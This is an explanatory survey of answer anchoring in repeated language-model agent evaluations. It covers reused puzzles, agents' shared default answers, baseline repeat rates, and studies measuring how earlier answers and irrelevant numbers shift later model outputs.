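# Answer anchoring in repeated agent evaluations

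## Arms, generations and the reused puzzle

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal in several steps and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers test whether a change, such as a longer memory or advice from an earlier agent, affects how well agents perform or what they choose to do. These experiments often use the same puzzle for every group of agents and, when agents work in succession, for every successor.

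An agent that has seen an answer to the puzzle, in its own history or in text left by another agent, may repeat it. The experiment then measures copying as well as the behaviour the researchers wanted to study. Answer anchoring occurs when seeing an answer earlier shifts the agent towards it more than the answer's value as evidence justifies. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. No single study covers the whole problem, so the evidence comes from work on puzzle solving, agent memory, human judgement and cultural transmission.

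### A puzzle with six valid answers

Suppose five couriers, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, each need a different delivery slot, numbered 1 to 5. Ada and Ben can work only in slots 1 and 2, which leaves slots 3, 4 and 5 for the others. Cleo cannot take slot 3 and Dan cannot take slot 4. Ada and Ben can fill their slots in two ways, and the other three can fill theirs in three, listed here in slot order: Dan, Cleo, Eve; Eve, Cleo, Dan; or Dan, Eve, Cleo. This gives 2 × 3 = 6 timetables that satisfy every condition, and the task accepts any of these valid candidates. The example is invented, but Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested language models on puzzles built the same way, with five entities, five values and a list of exclusions that leaves two, four or six valid assignments.

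Suppose a research team wants to know whether advice from a predecessor helps. It sets up two arms, or experimental conditions. In the arm with notes, one agent solves the courier puzzle and writes a short note for the next agent. The next agent reads this inherited note, attempts the same puzzle and writes its own note, and so on for eight agents. Each position in the chain is a generation. The term doesn't refer to model releases, and all eight agents can run on the same model. In the arm without notes, eight agents attempt the puzzle and receive nothing from one another, so the generation number is only a label. A run is one attempt by one agent at one puzzle, so one chain in each arm makes sixteen runs.

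The courier puzzle with these exclusions is one instance. Different exclusions would make different timetables valid, which would produce another instance of the same task family. A task family is a set of instances that share rules or a method of solution but differ in their answers. Studies differ a good deal in how alike the members of a family are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) drew 97 of its tasks from 46 families, one of which consists of making crosswords of various sizes, and gave less weight to tasks from large families because performance within a family is correlated. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, defined families more narrowly. Each of Liu's 56 small text worlds has hidden rules and comes in sixteen instances, which share those rules but differ in layout, starting values and the actions that reach the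 goal. Replaying the solution of one instance on another succeeded in at most 5% of cases.

The repeat rate is the share of runs whose answer equals a specified earlier answer. If agents without any contact chose evenly among the six timetables, a later agent would match the first agent's timetable one time in six. But Hou and Tang found that language models do not choose evenly among valid answers, so a much higher rate in the arm with notes may not be due to the notes. Even a real difference between the arms does not establish what the notes did.

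### Why experimenters reuse a puzzle

Experimenters usually reuse a puzzle to control for difficulty. If the arm with notes received an easy puzzle and the other arm a hard one, a difference in scores could reflect the puzzles alone. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) avoided this problem by running every selected task once under each of two conditions, with the same model weights, tool interface and evaluator, and changing only one configuration package. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that shared tasks also allow a task-by-task comparison, which removes much of the variation that comes from difficulty. In *UserSWE* (2026), eleven coding agents all worked through the same 72 tasks for this reason. It is easy, perhaps too easy, to extend the argument to a chain of generations. If generation 8 receives the same puzzle as generation 1, its better score can't be due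 to an easier puzzle.

Cost is another reason to reuse tasks. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reason about what other agents know, reports that producing one usable task costs $1 to $10 and takes one to two hours, since most candidates fail the checks. One run of a finished task cost between a fifth of a cent and about 26 cents, depending on the model. Vaccaro (2026) likewise writes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that adding an experimental configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. At those prices, a team can easily run a finished puzzle hundreds of times. Long tasks are much more expensive to run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports an average of about $48 per task, and an estimated $30,581 for one model to attempt the full benchmark. A team that can afford only a few such runs has a strong reason to give both arms the same tasks,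 because with so few runs a chance difference in difficulty could hide the effect it wants to measure.

Reusing a puzzle also makes grading easier. Once the experimenters know the six valid timetables, they can check an answer by looking it up. Every new instance needs its own answer key, and someone has to make sure that the key matches the puzzle. Mistakes happen in this work. Hou and Tang built some of their puzzles by removing clues from existing ones, and an audit found that the prompts still displayed the removed clues. They repaired the prompts and report only data from after the repair. Liu drafted sixty worlds, each with a solver program and a list of checkable facts, and dropped four that failed the admission tests.

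These are good reasons, and reuse does little harm as long as nothing passes from one run to the next, but chains are designed to pass something on.

### From chains of players to chains of agents

In a transmission chain, each participant receives material from the previous one, does something with it and passes the result to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) traces the design to Bartlett's 1932 experiments. *Growing knowledge culturally across generations to solve novel, complex tasks* (Tessler, Tsividis and colleagues, 2021) used it to study how people learn unfamiliar video games, with 80 people in ten chains of eight generations. Each person played ten simple games with two lives per game, and was told only that the arrow keys, and in some games the space bar, did something. After each game, the player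 wrote a message for the next person. The text box already contained the message the player had received, which they could keep, add to or delete.

The first generation completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the number rose by about 1.5 with each generation. The chains improved about as fast as people in a separate experiment who had played alone with unlimited lives. Tessler and colleagues concluded that language is enough to accumulate such knowledge. The messages give this some support, since players wrote about goals, dangers and strategies. However, every generation started each game from the same first level, so a message could help either by explaining how the game works or by describing a way through that level. A count of levels won does not separate the two. Tessler and colleagues also caution that an editable document preserves earlier gains almost automatically,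 and that other kinds of message might not produce the same growth.

Later studies replaced the human players with language models. Perez and colleagues passed texts down chains of 50 generations, with instructions to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They found that properties such as toxicity tended to converge from different starting texts, more strongly when the instructions were loose. Agreement late in a chain therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents preserved what the first one wrote. Liu's experiment is closer to the human one. Eight agents play one life each, and each leaves its successor a note of at most 300 characters. But Liu gives each successor a different instance, so a rule helps far more than a copied route, which is almost useless.

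Other experiments vary what an arm inherits. In *AgentGA* (2026), a new agent receives a folder of its predecessors' experiments and chooses when to open the files. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares three arms, in which agents receive summary cards from earlier tasks in the same series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. For two of the models, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, related and unrelated cards produced comparable final gains over no cards. Without the unrelated-card arm, the experimenters might well have attributed the gain to the cards' content.

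### Anchoring in human judgement

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value, and that they typically adjust too little. Different starting values therefore lead to different estimates, each biased towards its starting value. They called this anchoring. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10, and 45 in the group that saw 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

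An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Multiplying the first few numbers gives a larger result in the descending version, and both groups apparently adjusted too little from their partial results. An agent that returns to its own half-finished attempt at a puzzle may be anchored in a similar way, though the analogy is only suggestive.

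Anchoring is much easier to identify with the wheel than with an inherited note. The wheel's number carried no information about African countries, so any pull towards it was an error, whereas a predecessor's timetable may well be correct. A person's numerical estimate can also move part of the way towards an anchor, but an agent in the courier experiment returns either the earlier timetable or a different one, so anchoring can appear only as a higher repeat rate over many runs.

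### Four ways to give the same answer twice

Suppose the first two agents in the arm with notes both assign the slots, in order, to Ada, Ben, Dan, Cleo and Eve. The second agent might have produced this timetable without any note, because agents on the same model share a default answer, which is the valid answer the model gives most often when it has seen no earlier one. The arm without notes shows how often agents produce the timetable when nobody passes it on.

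The note may also have biased the second agent towards that timetable. To isolate this effect, the experimenters could draw one of the six valid timetables at random and put it in a note only as an example of the answer format. The random draw gives an agent no reason to prefer that timetable to the other five. If agents with the note still return that timetable more often than agents without it, the excess may be anchoring in roughly the sense of the wheel experiment.

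It is only a candidate, because copying can be sensible. If the note records that a checker accepted the timetable, and any valid timetable solves the task, an agent that reuses it saves effort and loses nothing. Even an unexplained timetable is worth a quick check. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, encountered the same ambiguity with numbers. Bose tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B using an index on which 0 means that the anchor had no effect and 1 means, in essence, that the model returned the anchor as its estimate. The median was exactly 0 for general-knowledge quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented ones; the human baseline is about 0.49. For an invented quantity, the anchor was the only information in the prompt, and Bose accepts that relying on it may have been rational, even though the result looks like extreme anchoring. To tell bias from good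 use of evidence, an experimenter has to know how useful the earlier answer was to the agent that received it.

The remaining possibility is that the second agent learned a rule. A note might contain no timetable, only a method, such as taking the couriers with the fewest open slots first, in alphabetical order, and giving each the earliest slot that works. On this instance the method leads directly to Ada, Ben, Dan, Cleo, Eve, so an agent that follows it repeats its predecessor's answer without having seen it. A new instance would help show whether the agent had learned the method or copied the timetable, because the method would still be useful and the old timetable would often fail. Liu's experiment gives some idea of what notes contain when their writers have not yet worked out the rules. In the ten worlds where the model gpt-6.1-sol lost most by relying on notes, true general rules made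 up 16% of its later notes and records of a single game made up 65%. Those records were of little use to successors who met a different instance, but on a reused puzzle some of them could have been the answer.

The four causes can act together, and the first two are especially hard to separate, because an agent that gives its default answer will usually write that answer into its note. Researchers also use "anchoring" in different senses. In *AbductionBench* (2026), the "anchoring step" is the first step of a model's reasoning at which it considers what will become its final answer, whether or not it has met that answer before. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, uses the word for the stronger influence of early speakers on a group's decision, and shows in a computational model that this can occur even among fully rational agents. Where researchers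 do mean the psychological effect, its size depends heavily on the set-up. Vaccaro varied the model, the prompt, the distance of the anchor and other choices across 2,430 combinations and obtained results from strongly negative to strongly positive. A figure for "anchoring" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the experiment's design, and a repeat rate is harder still, because it doesn't show why the later agent repeated the earlier answer.

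## Why models agree before they see an earlier answer

Agents in the arm without notes never see one another's timetables, but many of them will probably give the same one. Agreement in the arm with notes is evidence of copying only if it exceeds this baseline rate. Hou and Tang measured how strongly answers concentrate on a few solutions, using puzzles whose valid solutions they could list in full.

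### How often a model gives its default answer

Their symbolic puzzles have the same form as the courier puzzle, but with abstract entities and values in place of couriers and slots. The set has 24 puzzles with two valid solutions, 24 with four and 24 with six. They also removed clues from puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids written in ordinary English. Each original puzzle has one solution, and the 48 altered versions each have two, three or four.

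The experiment used four open-weight models: Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Each model received each problem in 32 separate requests, with a prompt that said any valid solution was acceptable. On the symbolic puzzles with six solutions, the default answer, meaning the one a model gave most often, made up 58–72% of valid outputs. If a model chose evenly at random, its most frequent answer would average about 26% over 32 draws. The default made up 78–88% on puzzles with two solutions, compared with 57% for random choice, and 65–78% on ZebraLogic puzzles with four solutions, compared with 35%.

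Different models often share a default answer. Excluding gpt-oss-120b, every pair of models had the same default on 63–81% of the symbolic problems and 66–77% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with about 30% and 39% expected by chance. Running successive generations on different models therefore does not avoid the problem.

Memorisation of published answers doesn't explain this agreement well, at least on ZebraLogic. Each puzzle's official solution remains valid after clues are removed, so a model that had memorised it could still return it. But official solutions made up 39 of 119 shared defaults, or 33%, compared with the 42% expected if models chose evenly among the valid solutions.

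### The first solution a search would reach

Hou and Tang propose that models behave as if they searched in a fixed order and reported the first complete solution. For example, a solver might place one courier at a time, try the slots in the order the puzzle lists them, back up if nothing fits, and stop at the first complete timetable. Its answer depends on which courier it places first. It could place the couriers in name order or start with those who have the fewest open slots, as many constraint-solving programs do.

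In the courier puzzle as it stands, assigning slots in name order gives the same timetable as starting with the couriers who have the fewest open slots. If Cleo and Eve swap restrictions, the two orders give different timetables. Cleo can now take slots 3, 4 or 5, Dan can take 3 or 5, and Eve can take 4 or 5, while Ada and Ben still share slots 1 and 2. In name order, Ada takes slot 1, Ben 2 and Cleo 3, which leaves 5 for Dan and 4 for Eve. If the couriers with the fewest open slots go first, Dan and Eve come before Cleo, so Dan takes 3, Eve takes 4, and Cleo gets 5. The answer changes again if the puzzle lists the slots from 5 down to 1.

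| Order of search | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers in name order | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Eve | Dan |
| Fewest open slots first | Ada | Ben | Dan | Eve | Cleo |
| Fewest open slots first, slots tried from 5 to 1 | Ben | Ada | Cleo | Eve | Dan |

All three timetables are valid. To find out which order better matches models' answers, Hou and Tang drew 48 new symbolic problems, showed each in four presentations and recorded the predictions before generating any answers. Where the two orders predicted different solutions, 42–48% of the outputs from the three smaller models matched "fewest options first" and 11–16% matched name order. In a post hoc check, the fewest-options rule matched the most frequent answer on 63–69% of all presentations, compared with 21% for a uniform guess.

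They also changed the default deliberately, which is stronger evidence than a match. When arbitrary words replaced the value labels, reversing the order in which the prompt introduced the values shifted outputs towards the newly predicted solution by 38–42 percentage points. Reversing the order of the exclusions shifted them by only 4–7 points. An ordered search would produce this asymmetry, because it tries values in their stated order but has to check every exclusion regardless of order.

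The same account helps explain why different models agree. When Hou and Tang relabelled the values, both models in a pair moved to the same new default on 64–75% of problems, against 22–27% by chance. The models seem to apply similar habits to the same text. But the account is incomplete. In these puzzles, the entity with the fewest options is also the one the exclusions mention most often, so the models may be responding to mentions rather than counting options. A fitted mixture of eight search procedures covers only about half to three quarters of the answers' probability, and the procedures describe what models output, not how they compute it.

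### Rarely given answers remain within reach

A model with a strong default might be unable to find the other solutions. Hou and Tang tested this by cueing, which means adding facts that leave only one chosen solution. In the modified courier puzzle, adding that Ben has slot 1 and Cleo has slot 4 would rule out five of the six timetables, but the model would still have to place the other three couriers.

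Models could usually reach a given solution when cued toward it. On symbolic problems with six solutions, the solution that a name-order search reaches last appeared in only 4–10% of answers given without a cue. With a cue, models reached the solution at each position 95–100% of the time on average. Cues were less reliable on ZebraLogic, where they worked 77–100% of the time, but they worked about as well for the other solutions as for the default. An earlier answer left in the conversation strengthened one model's preference for that answer but didn't make the alternatives harder to cue.

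A cue also makes the puzzle easier, so success does not show that the model considered the other solutions when it answered freely, but it does show that a low share mostly reflects preference. In the courier experiment, an agent may readily return a timetable that its note points towards, even if agents without notes almost never return it.

### The repeat rate of two independent runs

To summarise how widely a model spreads its answers, Hou and Tang use a measure they call breadth. If a puzzle has B valid solutions, and q(w) is the share of valid outputs that give solution w, then

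breadth = 1 / (B × Σ q(w)²),

where the sum runs over all B solutions. Breadth is 100% when the outputs are spread evenly and 1/B when they all coincide.

The sum in this formula is also the expected repeat rate when no information passes between runs. If two independent runs of the same model on the same prompt both give valid answers, the chance that both give solution w is q(w)², and summing over all solutions gives Σ q(w)². For example, if a model gives one of the six timetables, its default, in 65% of valid answers and each of the other five in 7%, independent runs agree about 45% of the time (0.65² + 5 × 0.07² = 0.447). The rate would be one in six, or 17%, only if the model chose all six equally often. With a default of 65%, about 45% is the lowest possible rate, because any unevenness among the other five would raise it.

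A chain of eight agents has seven neighbouring pairs. With these shares, about three of the pairs would match even if every note were blank. The published breadths imply similar repeat rates. On six-solution problems, breadth averages 41% for Qwen3-1.7B, 34% for Olmo and 45% for gpt-oss-20b, which correspond to repeat rates of roughly 40%, 49% and 37%. These are lower bounds on the average repeat rates across problems, because the mean of a set of positive numbers is never below their harmonic mean. Agreement between generations, or between arms, is evidence of transmission only if it exceeds this baseline.

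The 45% baseline is an average over the first agent's possible answers. Once the first answer is known, the expected repeat rate is that answer's own share, which is 65% for the default and 7% for each of the others. Three independent successors would all repeat the default 27% of the time, but they would all repeat a given 7% answer in only about one in 3,000 chains. A chain that starts from an unusual timetable is therefore much more informative, if the experimenters know how unusual it is.

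If the two runs come from different models, with shares q and r, the expected agreement is Σ q(w) × r(w). Two models with the shares in the example agree 45% of the time if they have the same default and only 11% if they don't, which is less often than if they chose evenly among the values. The baseline depends on the models and also on the wording, because the order in which the values are listed changes the default. Experimenters can estimate the baseline by running the same model on the same prompt without notes and counting matches between different runs. In a set of 32 runs, counting each run as a match with itself would add almost 2 percentage points to the 45%.

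### Stronger models and human solvers

Larger commercial models can be even more repetitive. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers differ, 1 − Σ q(w)², which is one minus the repeat rate. They sent each problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol eight times, each in a new conversation. Averaged over five kinds of task, 74% of pairs of correct answers were the same solution at the easiest of three difficulty levels, and 85% were at the hardest.

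On the hardest graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 answers were correct and 95% of pairs of answers matched, compared with about 19% expected from choosing evenly among the correct answers. If a chain of agents had worked on those problems, perfect copying could have raised the repeat rate by only five percentage points. In some of the other tasks, different routes to the same result count as different solutions, so the rates for those tasks are not strictly comparable with those for timetables.

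More attempts do not necessarily produce different solutions. With 512 requests per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of between one and four solutions to Python tasks that have several hundred. A method designed for variety does not always help either. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) describes a puzzle in which the goal is to make 24 from 2, 2, 4 and 6. The puzzle has five kinds of solution, but all sixteen outputs of the search method were 6 × 4 + 2 − 2.

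Training accounts for some of the concentration, though studies differ on which stage matters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers and gives every correct one the same reward. A solution that is slightly more common at first gets reinforced more often, which makes it more common still. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that such training narrowed the range of solutions Qwen2.5-3B produced in 14 of 15 comparisons. But reinforcement learning evidently isn't needed to create a default. In Hou and Tang's tests, a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Think that had only learned from example answers already gave its default 64% of the time, and later reinforcement learning made no measurable difference.

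People spread their answers more widely than models do. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles with three to eight solutions to 104 people and 100 times to each of three models. They scored the spread of correct answers from 0, for always the same solution, to 1, for an even spread. People averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.45 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.29 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers asked the models for the first correct answer that came to mind, which may have favoured default answers, but raising the models' reasoning effort did not consistently widen the spread. A repeat rate that would suggest copying in a chain of people may therefore be normal in a chain of agents, even without copying.

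### The dispute over homogeneity

Claims that models are also this uniform on open-ended requests are more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between responses exceeded 0.8. Different models also produced similar, and occasionally identical, responses.

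Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison lacked a proper baseline. Responses to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, but such responses share neither topic nor vocabulary, so almost any two answers to the same prompt will look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline is pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs have a similarity above 0.8. Responses in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared. As in the repeat-rate calculation, agreement has to be judged against how much would be expected anyway.

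In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of metaphors about time involved a river, and they do not claim that models are diverse. But people have long used the river metaphor too, so judging whether models are unusually uniform requires human answers to the same prompt. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares human answers with those of 23 downloadable models in 13 languages. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than pairs of people did. However, the study had only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. It ruled out length as the explanation for repetition within a single model, but not for similarity between models.

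*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares answers by exact matching, which avoids the problems with embeddings. It asked 105 models for a single word in each of 96 categories, eight times per model. In 28 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked for a tree, for example, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, although the human data come from American undergraduates in about 2004 and record only the first item on a longer list.

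Parikh also found that models that avoided the favourite tended to agree on the runner-up. Of the condiment answers that were not ketchup, 91% were mustard. Hou and Tang's models showed a weaker form of this tendency, choosing the second-ranked solution more often than an even choice among the alternatives would produce. A match on an answer other than the default is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it looks, unless the experimenters have measured how often models give that answer without seeing an earlier one.

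## How an earlier answer shifts the next one

Agents that run on the same model often agree without communicating, so the influence of an earlier answer is only the extra agreement it produces beyond that baseline. How to measure this depends on whether the answer is a number, such as an estimate or a score, or a choice from a fixed set, such as a timetable or a label.

### Two measures of the shift

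For numbers, the usual measure is the anchoring index. Some runs see a high anchor and others a low one, and the index compares the gap between their estimates with the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means both groups gave the same median estimate, and an index of 1 means their medians were as far apart as the anchors. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, the index was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36.

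Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, calculated the index for eleven models on 60 questions. They first asked each model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than the anchor, and then asked for an estimate. The average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 in studies of people. However, they took the absolute value of each index, so the averages don't show whether estimates moved towards the anchors or away from them.

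For answers from a fixed set, a suitable measure is the excess repeat rate:

excess repeat rate = repeat rate with the earlier answer shown − rate of the same answer without it.

If agents without notes return a certain timetable in 7% of runs, and agents whose note contains it return it in 40%, the excess is 33 percentage points. Both rates have to refer to the same timetable. An answer that agents give 65% of the time without a note can gain at most 35 points, so a small excess may reflect a high starting rate rather than a weak influence.

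### Repeating an answer to the same question

A small experiment by Hou and Tang is the closest to the courier puzzle. They gave Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct puzzles with two or four valid solutions, left an earlier answer in the conversation, asked again and compared the results with those from fresh conversations. When the earlier answer was the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next piece of text, the share of that answer rose by 15 points (95% interval 9 to 21). When the earlier answer was a different valid solution that the model had produced in one of 16 samples, its share rose by 33 points (26 to 40).

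The larger gain does not show that unusual answers influence the model more strongly, because the greedy answer will often be the default and so has less room to rise. The figures also come from a single model and fewer than 50 puzzles. Still, a 33-point shift towards an answer the model would seldom have chosen is large enough to change the outcome of many experiments.

Seeing a wrong earlier answer also makes a model more likely to give that answer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 sort commercial messages into three compliance classes. People had already set the correct labels. For each of 219 messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the result of a previous evaluation. GPT-4.1 chose that label for 18.7% of the messages, compared with 11.4% when it was not shown the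 label. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

For another 222 messages, the label was a mistake that an earlier classifier had made. GPT-4.1 repeated 82% of these mistakes when it saw the label and made 66% of them when it didn't, a difference of only 16 points. Telling the model that it was looking at a revision, without showing the label, left the rate at 66%, so the revision wording evidently explains little of the difference. The label may not explain all of it, because the prompt with the label also contained an attempt number.

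Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Pigeonholing*. They placed wrong answers in the conversation, as a suggestion from the user or as the model's own earlier replies. On 43 spatial-reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% after a user's suggestion and 37% after earlier replies. These figures don't measure how often the models repeated the wrong answer, because a model misled by one wrong answer can give a different one.

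Nam and colleagues also counted how many of seven smaller models' wrong answers to four-option science questions matched a planted wrong option. They chose that option at random from the three wrong ones, so a third of the wrong answers would match if the model ignored it. After two earlier replies with the planted option, 45–87% matched, depending on the model, and after ten, 75–99% did. After a single suggestion from the user, 35–89% matched. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest figure, barely above chance, but it reached 98% after ten earlier replies of its own.

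A correct answer can also reduce the variety of later ones. For five programming problems, Nam and colleagues wrote correct solutions with an unusual strategy, such as a table of every possible input instead of a general rule. On average, 28% of the models' programs matched the sample solution after a user had suggested it, and 20% did when it appeared as the model's earlier replies. After five such replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the problems. On another problem, however, the number of distinct programs it wrote rose from 8 to 16, so an example does not always reduce variety.

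It is not clear whether models give more weight to their own earlier answers or to other people's. In a test with 56 controversial claims, models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when a user supported it. In programming, wrong solutions did more damage when they came from the user. Results from an agent that rereads its own history therefore may not apply to an agent that reads someone else's note.

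### Shifts that do not follow the earlier answer

An earlier answer can change the next one without pulling it towards a particular value. Kapetanovic and colleagues also had eight model judges, which are language models that grade text, score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the judges gave lower scores on average than they did without this information. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

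The size of the fall did not always depend on the earlier score. When GPT-4.1 graded one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27 points. This slope means the same thing as an anchoring index. When the researchers added a warning to disregard earlier scores, the slope dropped to almost exactly zero. But the new scores were 0.46 points lower than scores given with the same warning and no earlier evaluation, compared with a fall of 0.43 without the warning. The warning would have appeared to work if the experiment had compared only high and low anchors, so experimenters also need runs with no anchor.

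In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found a similar complication in longer histories. Eleven models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, comments and meals after a conversation containing 5 to 50 verdicts on other items. These earlier verdicts were 90% "yes" in some conversations, 90% "no" in others, and evenly split in a neutral set. Temkit interprets the results as a pull towards the prevailing verdict, but the figures leave the direction in doubt. By the study's own formula, mostly "no" histories made another "no" less likely, and in a follow-up with GPT-4.1 Nano they raised the probability of "yes". The neutral histories shifted verdicts almost as much as the mostly "no" ones. The data do support the more limited conclusion that earlier verdicts change later ones, and that five have about as much effect as fifty.

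Even a one-word answer can affect how a model answers a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "yes" or "no" into a conversation as the model's own answer to a question, such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed by one token, the unit in which models read text, so any difference in the second answer came from that token. Armstrong repeated this for 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 models, and measured the effect as a change in the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no".

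Some of these shifts make sense, since someone who has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the researcher, not the model, chose the first answer, and the model was not asked to be consistent. The experiment therefore measures how strongly a model acts on an answer merely because the answer is attributed to it. The shifts also show that changing the question in a repeated evaluation does not necessarily remove the influence of earlier answers.

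### Where the effect arises inside a model

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. Researchers can run a model with and without an anchor, copy some of these numbers from one run into the other, and measure how much of the anchor's effect carries over. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions. They found that the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the output mainly through the first half of the layers, and concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect.

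Later work suggests that the depth depends on the model family. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested two Qwen and two Llama models on 100 multiple-choice questions. Before each question, they put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that included a number. They compared the answers with those given when a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. This control separates the effect of the number from that of the sentence, which the experiment on model judges could not do. In all four models, low numbers lowered the average answer and high numbers raised it. The gap between the low-number and high-number averages ranged from roughly 8% of the span of the answer options in the Llama base model to 34% in the instruction-tuned Qwen model.

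The researchers then estimated how much each connection between the models' components contributed to the anchoring effect. In the Llama models, the important connections were mostly in early layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in the Qwen models they were in the middle and later layers. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and the connections that mattered for low anchors accounted for the effect of high ones almost as well. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made a bigger difference to which connections mattered. When the researchers tested low anchors in the Qwen base model, that model's own top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%.

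Armstrong's experiment on yes-or-no answers suggests a simpler structure. The difference between a model's internal states after "yes" and after "no" defines a direction, and much of this direction was the same for chess, foods, animals and social groups. When Armstrong neutralised the shared direction in the relevant layers, at most 17% of the first answer's influence on the second remained in any model. Neutralising a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models. A refined version that skipped the first token did little damage to general language ability in 18 of 19 instruction-tuned models, though it changed some models' answers to questions asked on their own.

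The effect of the same direction can vary between settings. In one Qwen model, changing the system prompt, the general instruction at the start of a conversation, reversed how the model used the direction. In the smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten accounted for 28–40% of it. Findings about how a small model works internally may therefore not hold for a large one.

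These experiments show that irrelevant numbers and earlier answers have identifiable effects inside models. None of them used a puzzle with several valid answers or a note from another agent, so it is unknown whether models copy a timetable through the same mechanisms.

### Certainty and written reasoning

An anchor should have less influence when a model is more certain of its answer. Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, using six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 50 factual questions, such as how old Gandhi was when he died. The anchor was a sentence about a slot machine placed before each question, and they measured how much probability it moved among nine possible answers. They defined certainty as the probability of the model's most likely answer without the anchor. When certainty was one standard deviation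 higher, the anchor moved about 4 percentage points less probability. Once they had allowed for certainty, whether the model was correct made no detectable difference.

Two other studies are consistent with this. Temkit's histories had about twice the standardised effect on items where a model's verdict had varied most without a history as on items where it had never varied. Nam and colleagues found only a weak relation between how reliably a model solved a question at first and its accuracy after it saw wrong answers. Bose's finding that anchors moved estimates of invented quantities but not of familiar ones may therefore be due to certainty as much as to knowledge.

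A confident model may shift less toward an anchor partly because the same increase in log-odds adds fewer percentage points to an unlikely rival answer. For example, if an anchor adds 1 to the rival's log-odds, a rival that started at 30% rises to 54%, but one that started at 3% rises only to 8%.

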